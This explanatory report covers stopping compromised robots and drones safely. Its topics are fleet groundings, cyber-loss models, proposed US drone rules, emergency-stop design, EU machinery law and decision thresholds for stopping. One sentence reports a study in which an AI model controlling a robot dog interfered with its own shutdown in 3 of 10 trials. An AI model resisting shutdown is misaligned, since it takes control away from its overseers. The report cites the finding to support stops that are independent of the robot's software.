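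The drones may also be hardest to keep apart at this moment. If the traffic service has failed or been compromised, many drones leave their planned routes just as they lose the system that warns them of each other. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* mentions a US Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. An operator can reduce the danger by giving each drone its own return height and landing slot before takeoff, so that the drones don't have to coordinate with each other in an emergency.

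Human operators can also be a bottleneck, so a fallback that relies on them can work well for one drone but fail when a whole fleet uses it. Suppose one operator supervises 10 drones and needs two minutes to find a safe landing place for each. If all 10 request help at once and each has enough battery for 10 minutes, the operator can help only five, and the other five have to land on their own.

Something similar happened on the ground in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm this first. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its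 service during the power cut.

A lost connection can also stop cars. In August 2023, about ten driverless taxis from Cruise blocked streets in San Francisco. Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. These incidents weren't attacks either, but an attacker who could cut power or jam a network might cause the same kind of halt without hacking the cars themselves.

A stopped car can block an ambulance, but it won't fall, and staff can take an hour to fetch it. A drone has to find a place to land before its battery runs out, so a drone fleet needs fallbacks that work without a person's response. Operators should practise these fallbacks with many drones at once, at least in simulation.

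### What a grounding costs

Grounding a fleet that delivers goods like shampoo causes late parcels and lost sales, but patients may have to wait for treatment if the drones carry medicine or blood.

The best evidence on this comes from Rwanda, where the American company Zipline flies blood to hospitals. *Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda* (Nisingizwe et al., 2022) analysed more than 12,000 orders from 2017 to 2019 and found that drone deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road. A grounding would therefore lengthen the average wait to more than two hours even if a vehicle and driver were ready, which is longer than most patients with severe bleeding can wait.

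The drones also reduced the amount of blood expiring in hospitals by about two-thirds a year after hospitals began using them. One likely reason is that hospitals can order blood when they need it instead of keeping a large stock. But a hospital that has reduced its stock can run out sooner if the drones are grounded.

The study measured delivery times and expired blood during normal service. It did not measure deaths or the effects of a grounding. Still, it suggests how a medical operator should prepare for one. Hospitals can keep a reserve of the items that patients need within an hour, and the operator can keep road vehicles available. The operator may also be able to ground only part of the fleet. If an intruder has reached the software that assigns routes, staff might check a few drones and routes by hand and keep them flying for urgent orders.

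### A model of how an attack spreads

Insurers have almost no past losses to help them estimate what a cyberattack on a drone fleet might cost. *Cyber Risk Loss Distribution for Various Scale Drone Delivery Systems*, by Chiaradonna, Jevtic and Lanchier, therefore presents a mathematical model of such losses. The journal *Risk Sciences* published a version in 2025.

The model uses percolation theory, which describes how something spreads through a network of random connections. It places drones at random and links those that can communicate. An attack starts at one point and crosses each link with a certain probability, and every drone it reaches adds to the loss. By repeating this many times, the researchers can estimate how likely losses of different sizes are. They also vary signal strength, communication range and each drone's vulnerability, and consider both single-layer and multilayer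 networks.

A simplified example shows why the probability matters so much. Suppose each drone has links to 10 others, and the attack crosses each link with probability *p*. On average, a compromised drone passes the attack on to at most 10*p* others. If 10*p* is less than 1, the average number of compromised drones is at most:

1 / (1 − 10*p*)

At a probability of 5%, a single break-in reaches an average of at most 2 drones. At 9%, the average is at most 10. At 10% or more, the formula no longer gives a limit, and a break-in could reach much of the fleet. Near this threshold, a small improvement in security can prevent a large loss.

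According to KeAi's *New Model Quantifies Cyber Risks in Drone Delivery Networks* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, better communication protocols and better-distributed defences can significantly reduce losses when an attack doesn't spread easily, but losses tend to rise when it does.

These results come from simulations and depend on the assumption that attacks spread from drone to drone. That assumption fits a swarm whose drones share data better than a fleet in which each drone communicates mainly with a central server. An intruder who controls that server can reach every drone directly, so reducing the links between drones would hardly help. The model's background figure of 2,000 commercial drone deliveries a day worldwide dates from 2022, and Amazon alone now makes about three times as many.

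Skysong Innovations' *Cyber Risk Loss Modeling for Drone Delivery Systems* (2025) offers the model for licensing, with insurance pricing and risk assessment as possible uses. An operator could use the model to compare two designs for a fleet. A premium based on it would be less reliable than that comparison, because nobody yet has the data to check the predicted losses.

### The proposed US rules

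The FAA currently approves most long-distance drone deliveries in the United States case by case. Its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposes general rules, in a new Part 108 of the aviation regulations, for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. Companies could deliver packages under a permit but would need a certificate for larger or riskier operations, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The limits would be stricter where more people live below the route, and drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings.

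Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) sets out the cybersecurity duties:

- **Operators** would need a written policy for protecting their systems, limiting employees' access and responding to attacks, and would have to review it every year. They would have to report unauthorised access, or any cybersecurity incident in which they lost control of a drone.
- **Traffic services** and similar data providers would need a comparable policy. They would have to report unauthorised access and any unplanned outage.
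- **Manufacturers** would have to protect their drones from unauthorised electronic interference. They would also have to tell the FAA about any identified hazard within 10 days.

Operators would have to report an incident within 96 hours of when it happened, not when they discovered it, which could be impossible. The intruders in the Triton case spent almost a year in the plant's networks, and a drone operator who discovered a break-in after a week would already be late. The report must also identify the flaws that led to the incident, which investigators may not know after four days, though the proposal allows operators to add information later.

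The manufacturers' duty covers malicious software and attacks through suppliers, but its definition of electronic interference excludes jamming. A drone could therefore meet the requirement and still respond badly when someone jams its satellite signals or command link.

Other parts of the proposal deal with lost links less directly. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* says that one flight coordinator could monitor several drones, and that automation should keep each drone stable even after equipment fails. Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update* says the proposal would prohibit manual control altogether. A coordinator couldn't rescue a drone by steering it, so a safe response to a lost link would have to be set before takeoff. That response would have to cover where the drone flies and lands, as well as how it stays stable.

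The proposal also aims to make lost links less likely by restricting command links on the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands, which many other devices use. *Part 108*, by the training company Drone U, asks the FAA to keep allowing command links on these bands. DJI's *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone* argues that most drones depend on these bands, that it is unclear what could replace them, and that drones typically have fail-safe systems for interference. DJI has a commercial interest because it makes drones that use these bands. Its point about fail-safe systems is also weaker for a delivery fleet flying over houses, where even a well-executed emergency landing can put a heavy drone in somebody's yard.

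On 3 December 2026, AVweb reported that the FAA's final rule was still under review at the White House office that checks new regulations, where it had been since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay partly to a government shutdown and partly to a second round of comments on technology for detecting and tracking aircraft. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the public proposal is "very much what's coming". Operators can use the proposal to start preparing, but the reporting deadline and the limits on radio bands could still change.

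## Designing a stop that works and that attackers cannot misuse

Every robot needs a safe response that its designers have prepared in advance, and the most basic one is a stop. The stop must work even when an attacker controls everything else on the robot, and nobody unauthorised may be able to trigger it. These demands conflict because each additional way to trigger a stop gives an attacker another way to misuse it, and each check on who is triggering it can delay the stop in a real emergency.

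### A button beside the robot and a stop over the network

Designers usually handle the conflict with two separate controls. One is a button on or near the robot, wired directly to the circuit that stops it. It has no login, so a cleaner or a visitor can use it. A saboteur can use it too, but has to be in the room and can stop only the machines wired to that button. The other is a remote stop, which works over a network or radio link. An attacker might reach it from far away, so it needs authentication, a log and limits on what it can do.

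The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which new machines in the EU must meet from January 2027, requires an emergency stop to be quickly accessible and to work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. It also requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to signals from the intended control units. Once pressed, the emergency stop must stay engaged until a person deliberately releases it, and releasing it may only permit a restart, not cause one. If the button acts directly on the power circuit, an intruder on the network can't undo the stop.

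Authentication doesn't have to slow a remote stop. A handheld stop transmitter can authenticate itself to the robot at the start of a shift and keep doing so in the background, so the operator only has to press a button. Each message should carry a number that never repeats, or an attacker could record a genuine stop command and resend it later.

Limits on remote stop commands might let a user stop only the robots on one site, or choose only a stop that suits the task. A log should record who sent each command and what the robot was doing at the time, and an intruder who gains access to the robot shouldn't be able to erase the log. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, and to keep records of interventions and safety software versions for five years.

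The Vision 60, the four-legged robot described earlier, met neither demand. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could trigger its emergency stop without a login. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) also lists Play and Pause among the commands that need no login, so an outsider could presumably restart the robot after the operator had paused it. The flaw that let an intruder lock out the operator could also keep the operator's stop command from reaching the robot.

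Before these flaws became public in July 2026, an earlier INCIBE advisory with the same title described a similar weakness in another version of the robot's software, which let an attacker impersonate the control tablet. Adding a login to the app would keep outsiders from sending the stop command, but an operator whose connection an intruder had cut would still need a stop that uses a different link.

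Authenticating the stop command also does not prevent attackers from triggering the robot's automatic stop. On the Raven II, the researchers kept triggering it by repeating a single out-of-range movement command. Movement commands therefore need authentication as well.

### Making the stop independent

Suppose malicious software on a factory arm's main computer drives the arm towards a worker and ignores every command to halt. Four parts of the design determine whether the stop still works.

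A safety controller on its own hardware keeps working when the main computer is compromised. It also needs sensor readings that the main computer can't alter, because otherwise an attacker can make a fast-moving arm appear slow. Separate hardware is not enough if an intruder can log in to the controller, as on the MiR transport robots that have a default password for it.

**A separate power path.** The safety controller operates relays between the power supply and the motors. When the relays open, no command from the main computer can drive the arm. For a category 1 stop, the safety controller can signal the main computer to brake the arm, then open the relays after a fixed time, whether or not the arm has stopped. With a half-second delay, malicious software could keep the arm moving at 1 metre per second for another half a metre before the mechanical brakes engage.

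**Fixed limits.** The main software must not be able to rewrite the maximum speed, force or working area. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Where people need to adjust a limit, the controller can require a key at the machine, but they have to remove the key afterwards, as the Triton case showed.

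A watchdog timer stops the robot if a regular signal from the controller or the operator's transmitter fails to arrive. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a specified time.

A slightly longer timer can make spurious stops much rarer. Suppose a transmitter sends a signal every 50 milliseconds and the radio link loses 1% of them at random. A robot that stops after three missing signals in a row will stop spuriously about once every 14 hours. If it waits for a fourth, it will do so about once every 58 days of continuous operation. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels only 7.5 centimetres further during the extra wait. Real interference comes in bursts, so spurious stops would probably be more frequent in both cases.

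A watchdog stops the robot when an expected signal goes missing. It can't replace the fixed limits, because attackers who compromise the software can keep sending the signal while they misuse the robot. Anyone with a jammer can also trigger the stop by blocking the signal, and no login can prevent that. The stop therefore has to be safe at whatever moment an attacker chooses.

A stop that is independent of the main software is more important when an AI model runs the robot, because the model may interfere with its own shutdown. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog did this in 3 of 10 physical trials.

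### How many signals it should take

Designers can also use several stop channels, each with its own sensor and wiring. In the table, each channel is assumed to fail 1% of the times the robot needs to stop, and to send a false stop signal on 1% of days.

| Arrangement | Chance that a needed stop fails | Chance of a false stop on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop the robot | 0.01% | 1.99% |
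| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two can stop the robot | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, the designer must choose between a stop that rarely fails and one that rarely happens by mistake. A third channel improves both but requires more equipment. If a stop does little harm, as on many factory arms, it makes sense to let either of two channels trigger it alone. Three channels are better suited to a machine that is dangerous to stop.

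The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. If all three share a password, an intruder who learns it can block or trigger them together, and the third channel adds almost nothing. Shared power supplies, update servers and maintenance laptops cause the same problem.

Standards for safety equipment set a minimum reliability in a similar way. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-control maker KEBA, lists the options in the 2025 edition. One requires the probability of a dangerous failure of a safety function to be less than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a limit equivalent to an average of one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous use. Another requires hardware that still works after a single fault.

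These figures cover failures from worn relays and faulty chips, but they can't account for an attacker, who might defeat the stop function on the first attempt and then do the same to every robot of that model. A buyer should therefore ask for evidence that the stop is secure, as well as its reliability rating.

### Letting a simple controller take over

A full stop is excessive when the robot can still work safely. Run-time assurance instead lets a complex controller operate while the robot stays within limits. A monitor checks the robot's position and speed. If the complex controller is about to make a safe recovery impossible, a much simpler controller takes over and brings the robot back or holds it still.

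A monitor that can switch to a simple backup controller is useful because nobody can check every possible behavior of a large program or an AI model. Engineers may be able to verify a backup controller that only brakes and hovers, but they have to show that it works from every position and speed at which the monitor might switch to it.

The monitor has to switch early enough. For a drone flying straight towards the edge of its permitted area, the switching distance is:

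d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b + m

Here *v* is the drone's speed, *t* the delay before the backup takes effect, *a* the strongest acceleration the drone is capable of, *b* its braking rate and *m* a margin for error in its position. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second, the delay is 0.5 seconds, acceleration and braking are both 3 metres per second squared, and the margin is 5 metres:

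- The drone covers 7.9 metres during the delay and reaches 16.5 metres per second.
- It then needs 45.4 metres to brake.
- With the margin, the monitor has to switch about 58 metres from the edge.

The acceleration term accounts for attackers. A designer who assumed constant speed during the delay would set the limit at 50 metres. Malicious software could then speed up at the last moment and carry the drone about 3 metres past the edge, even if the monitor measured its position exactly. At half the speed, the monitor can wait until the drone is about 23 metres from the edge, so flying slowly leaves more room for normal work.

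A monitor that hands control back to the complex controller as soon as the drone is inside the limit may switch back and forth repeatedly. It should wait until the drone is well inside the limit. If there is any sign of an attack, the complex controller should stay off until someone has examined it.

Run-time assurance needs trustworthy sensors and a simple, safe action to fall back on. If an attacker spoofs the only source of position data, the monitor will switch to the backup controller at the wrong place. The detector that Alemzadeh and colleagues built for the Raven II is related, since it predicts the effect of each command and can hold the arm still. But no simple backup controller can finish sewing up an artery, so in surgery a person has to take over.

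### Fallbacks and what they depend on

Designers can give a robot graded fallbacks, from slowing down to cutting the power. The gentler fallbacks usually need more of the robot to be working.

| Fallback | What has to work | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The main controller | A compromised robot keeps moving |
| Hold position | Motors and joint sensors | The robot keeps pressing on someone it has trapped |
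| Move to a safer place | The main controller and an accurate picture of the surroundings | The robot hits or drags somebody it hasn't detected |
| Hand over to a person | The link, the controls and a person who is ready | Nobody responds in time |
| Brake and cut the power | Relays and mechanical brakes | A load drops or the robot falls |

A safety controller can start with the gentlest fallback that suits the situation and move to a stronger one if the robot doesn't respond by a deadline. The default fallback matters most when the robot misclassifies its situation, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

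A human-driven car hit a pedestrian that evening and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over with the pedestrian underneath.

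The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already moving. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but the software detected a slipping wheel and entered a reduced mode. This mode slowed the car gradually, and it took another three seconds to stop, although one report describes an "immediate stop".

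Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable, stopped condition, not necessarily one with minimal risk. The taxi was already in a safer state when it stopped, and the fallback took it out of that state.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The system carried out a response its designers had chosen, so an independent processor or a more reliable relay would not have helped. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. This seems right, since blocking a lane for a few minutes usually does far less harm than moving a car with somebody under it.

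Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software. The recall notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the fault as pulling over after a collision when that is not the desired response. Krisher (2023) reports that the updated cars would remain stationary in similar cases. The fix still depends on the car recognising such a case, and the car originally failed to recognise its situation correctly.

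Staying still can also do harm. The taxi came to rest with a tyre on at least one of the pedestrian's legs, and a car that stopped on a railway crossing would have to move. A safer default would be to stay put after any impact the software can't fully classify, until a person has looked at the cameras. The operator would then need enough staff to respond quickly, and Waymo found it difficult to do so during the San Francisco power cut.

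### Robots that fall without power

A robot that balances on legs falls when its power is cut, so designers cannot safely cut the power unless the robot first gets close to the ground. Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid falls from standing, and its centre of mass drops from 0.9 metres above the floor to 0.1 metres. The fall releases about 470 joules, roughly as much as the delivery drone landing under a parachute. If the robot first crouches until its centre of mass is at 0.4 metres, the fall releases about 180 joules.

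A robot needs its balancing software to crouch, and an attacker may control that software. The safety controller can therefore order a crouch, wait one second and then cut the power even if the robot has not crouched. In that second, compromised software could walk the robot 1.5 metres towards somebody at 1.5 metres per second, and a robot 1.7 metres tall could then fall in the same direction. The floor would have to be clear for at least 3.2 metres around the robot, which is easier to arrange in a factory than in a hospital corridor. Brakes that lock the joints might slow the collapse, but a rigid robot can still topple.

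In Europe, the Machinery Regulation requires that losing power or a network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Makers of balancing robots must show how their machines comply, but they have no finished safety standard to follow. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, existing ones for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover the hazards of self-balancing machines.

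That standard will be ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 the standard's page listed it as a committee draft under consultation. According to Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard would be published around mid-2028 if the schedule holds.

The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out flying robots, exoskeletons and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A second part will deal with how companies install these robots. A humanoid in a shop or a hospital, where people would be less prepared for it to fall, would need a different standard.

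### Who should hold a remote stop

Someone also has to decide who can use a remote stop. The main candidates are the robot's operator, its manufacturer and the state.

Operators usually know best what a stop would do at that moment. A surgical team knows whether a clamp is on an artery, and plant staff know whether somebody is inside the robot cell. But operators may not know that the same attack has hit other sites, and they lose money when the robot stands idle. They may also have lost control of their network to an intruder, who could then have the same access to the stop.

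The maker can see patterns across many customers, may be the first to learn of a flaw, and can act quickly. Cruise, which ran its own cars, paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023. But a maker doesn't know what each robot is doing and may have reasons to delay. According to Koopman, Cruise did not volunteer information about the dragging to regulators, which makes it hard to rely on a company's judgement alone. A maker could also misuse its stop in a dispute over payment, or a government could force it to stop robots in another country.

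The state has the strongest claim to stop a robot when it endangers the public and neither company will act. It may not need a technical switch to do this. California's regulators asked Cruise to scale back its operations after a crash with a fire engine, and later suspended them by order. An order takes longer than a signal, but it identifies the responsible authority, and the company can challenge it in court. A state switch would also be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and a later government might use it for other purposes.

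The greatest danger in giving the maker or the state a switch is the number of machines it can stop. Suppose a maker has 1,000 robots in hospitals, and each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misused in a given year. If every robot has its own switch, about one robot a year stops wrongly, and its hospital can probably cope. If one switch controls them all, the average is still one robot a year, but now there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 1,000 stop at once, leaving no hospital able to borrow a replacement from another.

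Stopping the robots in batches limits the damage from a mistaken stop. If the maker stops 50 at a time and waits five minutes between batches to check the effects, it can discover a mistake after the first 50. Stopping all 1,000 then takes 95 minutes longer, and a real intruder may still control some of them during that time. Batches are therefore a good choice for a software flaw that nobody is using yet, but a poor one for an attack in progress.

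A remote party can also keep a robot from starting its next operation, shift or flight while letting the current one finish. This removes much of the danger of stopping at the wrong moment, but it is too slow if the robot is already hurting people.

On balance, the operator should hold the immediate stop. The maker should normally be able only to block new starts, with two people approving any action that affects many sites, and the state should act through orders. The case for giving the maker an immediate stop is stronger if it also runs the robots, as with many drone fleets. This division is based on reasoning and a few cases, and the best division could change if attacks began to spread faster than operators could respond.

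Under the Machinery Regulation, a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, such as a transport robot, may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may do this only while the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera. Taken literally, this rule means that an attacker who blinds the cameras also takes away the remote stop. The machine must therefore stop by itself when necessary, and the regulation requires the machine's own control system to perform the safety functions.

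### What the standards and the law require

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself and replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. It has separate clauses on emergency stops, protective stops, limits on stopping time and distance, and moving a robot without drive power, which may be needed to free a trapped person. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

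The 2025 edition of the standard requires a security assessment. For this it refers to IEC TS 63074, which in turn relies on the IEC 62443 series, according to ELE Times. A contributor to the standard, writing in that article, would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) lists medical, military and airborne robots among the exclusions, so the standard does not cover surgical robots or delivery drones.

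IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Plants group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between them. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). A plant could put its safety controllers in their own zone with a higher target than the rest of the line. The series also requires that access controls not block essential functions, which supports having a stop button that needs no login.

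Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The Machinery Regulation is law, and it requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there is no transition period and that an outside body must assess any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function.

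| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | ISO 10218-1:2025 replaces the 2011 edition |
| 27 July 2026 | An EU law moves the rules for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, applies in full |
| About mid-2028 | ISO 25785-1 is due, on its drafting timeline |
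| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for adding the AI rules to the Machinery Regulation |

Manufacturers have tried to delay the cybersecurity requirements. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asks the European Commission to apply them only from 11 December 2027, together with the Cyber Resilience Act, because the requirements are unclear and the supporting standards will arrive too late. One of these standards, prEN 50742 on protection against corruption, was still in development when Nemko described it. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports an industry estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million per machine platform. European trade unions oppose a delay and argue that companies have known about the dangers of remote access for years.

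In March 2026, IBF Solutions recorded no decision on an extension. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the date of application, so a manufacturer would be unwise to count on more time.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change to the AI rules leaves AI safety components in machines without equivalent rules of their own until the Commission adds them, which could take until August 2028. EUROGIP replies in effect that the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. Those requirements cover a failed or corrupted stop, but they give less guidance on how to test an AI system that decides when to trigger one.

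## Deciding whether to stop a robot, with worked cases

Even a well-designed stop can injure someone if it comes at the wrong moment, so a person or a program has to decide when to use it. The decision is easy if the robot is about to hurt somebody and a stop would prevent it. In most other cases, the operator has to weigh the chance that an attacker controls the robot against the harm a stop would do.

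### When to stop without calculating

If a factory arm is swinging towards a worker, whoever sees it should press the emergency button. Stopping the arm removes the danger whether an attacker, a fault or a programming error caused the movement. Likewise, if a surgical instrument moves while the surgeon's hands are still, the surgeon should halt the arms first and look for the cause afterwards.

This applies only if stopping the robot removes the danger, which it may not do if a drone is above a crowd or a robot arm has pinned someone against a wall.

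Other decisions are easy because stopping the robot causes almost no disruption. If a transport robot is charging, staff can take it out of service on a slight suspicion, and a surgical team can postpone an operation if the patient is still on the ward.

### A rule for the other cases

Let *p* be the probability that the robot is compromised. Three losses matter:

- *C* is the loss if a compromised robot keeps running.
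- *S1* is the loss from stopping a compromised robot.
- *S0* is the loss from stopping a sound one.

The fourth outcome, a sound robot that keeps running, is the baseline and counts as zero. *C* is an average over all compromised robots, including those whose intruder never does anything. If one intruder in ten would cause a loss of 2,000 and the others none, *C* is 200.

The expected loss from each choice is:

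Keep running: *p* × *C*

Stop: *p* × *S1* + (1 − *p*) × *S0*

Stopping is better when its expected loss is smaller, which is the case when:

*p* > *S0* / (*S0* + *C* − *S1*)

The rule works only if *C* is greater than *S1*. If stopping a compromised robot does at least as much harm as letting it run, no value of *p* justifies a stop, and the operator needs a different response.

The numbers in this section are illustrative. If *S0* and *S1* are both 1 and *C* is 50, the operator should stop the robot when *p* is above 2%. If *C* is 200, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

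Medicine has used the same rule for decades. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe it as treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. For a robot, *B* is *C* − *S1* and *H* is *S0*. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice. For example, if a hospital calls a robot compromised only once it moves dangerously, *p* already includes the chance of dangerous movement, so the hospital shouldn't also reduce *C* to account for it.

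*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) derives a similar threshold for computer networks. The best policy is to act once the probability of an intrusion, given all the alerts and login attempts so far, exceeds a fixed level. A robot needs a threshold that changes during the task, because the harm from stopping it changes.

### What an alarm adds

An alarm raises *p*, but often by less than people expect. Suppose attackers compromise the robot in 1 of every 10,000 operations. An alarm detects 95% of these cases and also goes off in 1% of operations with a sound robot. In a million operations, 100 robots are compromised and the alarm detects 95 of them. It also goes off in 9,999 of the remaining 999,900 operations. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are genuine, so *p* after an alarm is about 0.9%. As a formula:

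*p* after an alarm = *r* × *d* / (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Here *r* is the share of operations with a compromised robot, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% makes *p* about ten times as high:

| False alarm rate | *p* after an alarm | Stop if *C* is 50? | Stop if *C* is 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | No | Yes |
| 0.1% | 9% | Yes | Yes |

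Detecting more compromises helps much less. If the alarm detected every compromise but still had a 1% false alarm rate, *p* would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm without considering how rare the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a system that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do.

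It also matters whether a false alarm rate is measured per command or per operation. A surgical robot that receives a command every millisecond receives 3.6 million an hour. To keep false alarms to 1% of one-hour operations, a detector that checks each command must wrongly flag fewer than 3 commands in a billion.

Alemzadeh and colleagues' detector had a false alarm rate of 11.8% for altered motor commands. If it gave false alarms in the same share of operations, *p* after an alarm would be only about 0.08%. But the rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary surgery, because the tests were simulated attacks, some of which had no harmful effect. A hospital would need to measure false alarms during normal operations before deciding what an alarm should trigger.

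### Actions short of a stop

The operator often has more than two choices. Suppose the robot's safety controller can slow it down. Slowing down causes a loss of 0.1 if the robot is sound and limits the loss to 20 if it is compromised.

| Action | Loss if sound | Loss if compromised | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | 200 | Below 0.06% |
| Slow down | 0.1 | 20 | Between 0.06% and 4.5% |
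| Stop | 1 | 1 | Above 4.5% |

At 0.9%, slowing down has an expected loss of about 0.3, compared with 1 for stopping and 1.9 for continuing at normal speed. Without the slower mode, stopping was justified above 0.5%. The slower mode loses this advantage if the attacker can switch it off, so the safety controller has to enforce it.

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, studied graded responses on an imitation of a company's computer network. The defender first revokes users' certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses and finally blocks all outside traffic. They proved that, if stronger alerts reliably point towards an intrusion, the first action should have the lowest threshold and the last one the highest. In their tests, however, the alerts caused by the two more skilled attackers mostly looked like those on a normal day, a problem that adjusting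 the thresholds can't solve.

Research on robots is at an earlier stage. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (2026) gives the example of a wheeled robot with eight cameras and four arms, which can keep working after an attack disables some of them as long as it still has the ones the task requires. In *RobResilience*, Imrell, Miotto and Mohammadi Kashani (2026) implemented such a framework in software and ran it on a simulated robot in eight attack scenarios. The software checks whether the robot's performance is within safe limits and takes countermeasures when it isn't. In practice, this would work only if the operator knew which parts the attacker had reached.

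### Waiting for one more check

Getting a second check can be better than deciding immediately. Suppose an operator has had one alarm, so *p* is 0.9%, and can consult an independent sensor with the same accuracy. *p* rises to about 47% if the second sensor confirms the alarm and falls to about 0.05% if it doesn't.

With *C* at 200, stopping immediately costs 1 and letting the robot run costs 1.9 on average. Waiting for the check, and stopping only if it confirms the alarm, costs about 0.11 plus any damage during the wait. Waiting is therefore better unless a compromised robot could do about half its total damage before the result arrives. The second sensor must be independent, because two programs that read the same falsified data will agree.

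In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this kind of choice. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Research on computer networks has similar results. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) separates the question of which action to take from when to take it, and finds a range of probabilities in which waiting is best. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for a set time after a signal, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes detection useless.

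A physical process can pass the point of no return while the operator waits. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, describe a simulated water tank with a capacity of 100 units. The level is rising by 1.5 units a second, and the inlet valve takes 3 seconds to close. The latest level at which closing the valve still helps is:

100 − 1.5 × 3 = 95.5

The alarm threshold was 90, but the level had reached 96 by the time recovery began. The tank overflowed even though the alarm was correct and the operator did the right thing.

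Abbas and colleagues also tested two existing attack detectors. Of the attacks they detected, one caught 72% too late for the planned recovery to work, and the other caught 80% too late. The attacks apparently came from the researchers' own tool, which searches for attacks that cause this problem, so the percentages don't show how common late detection is in general, but they do show that it can happen.

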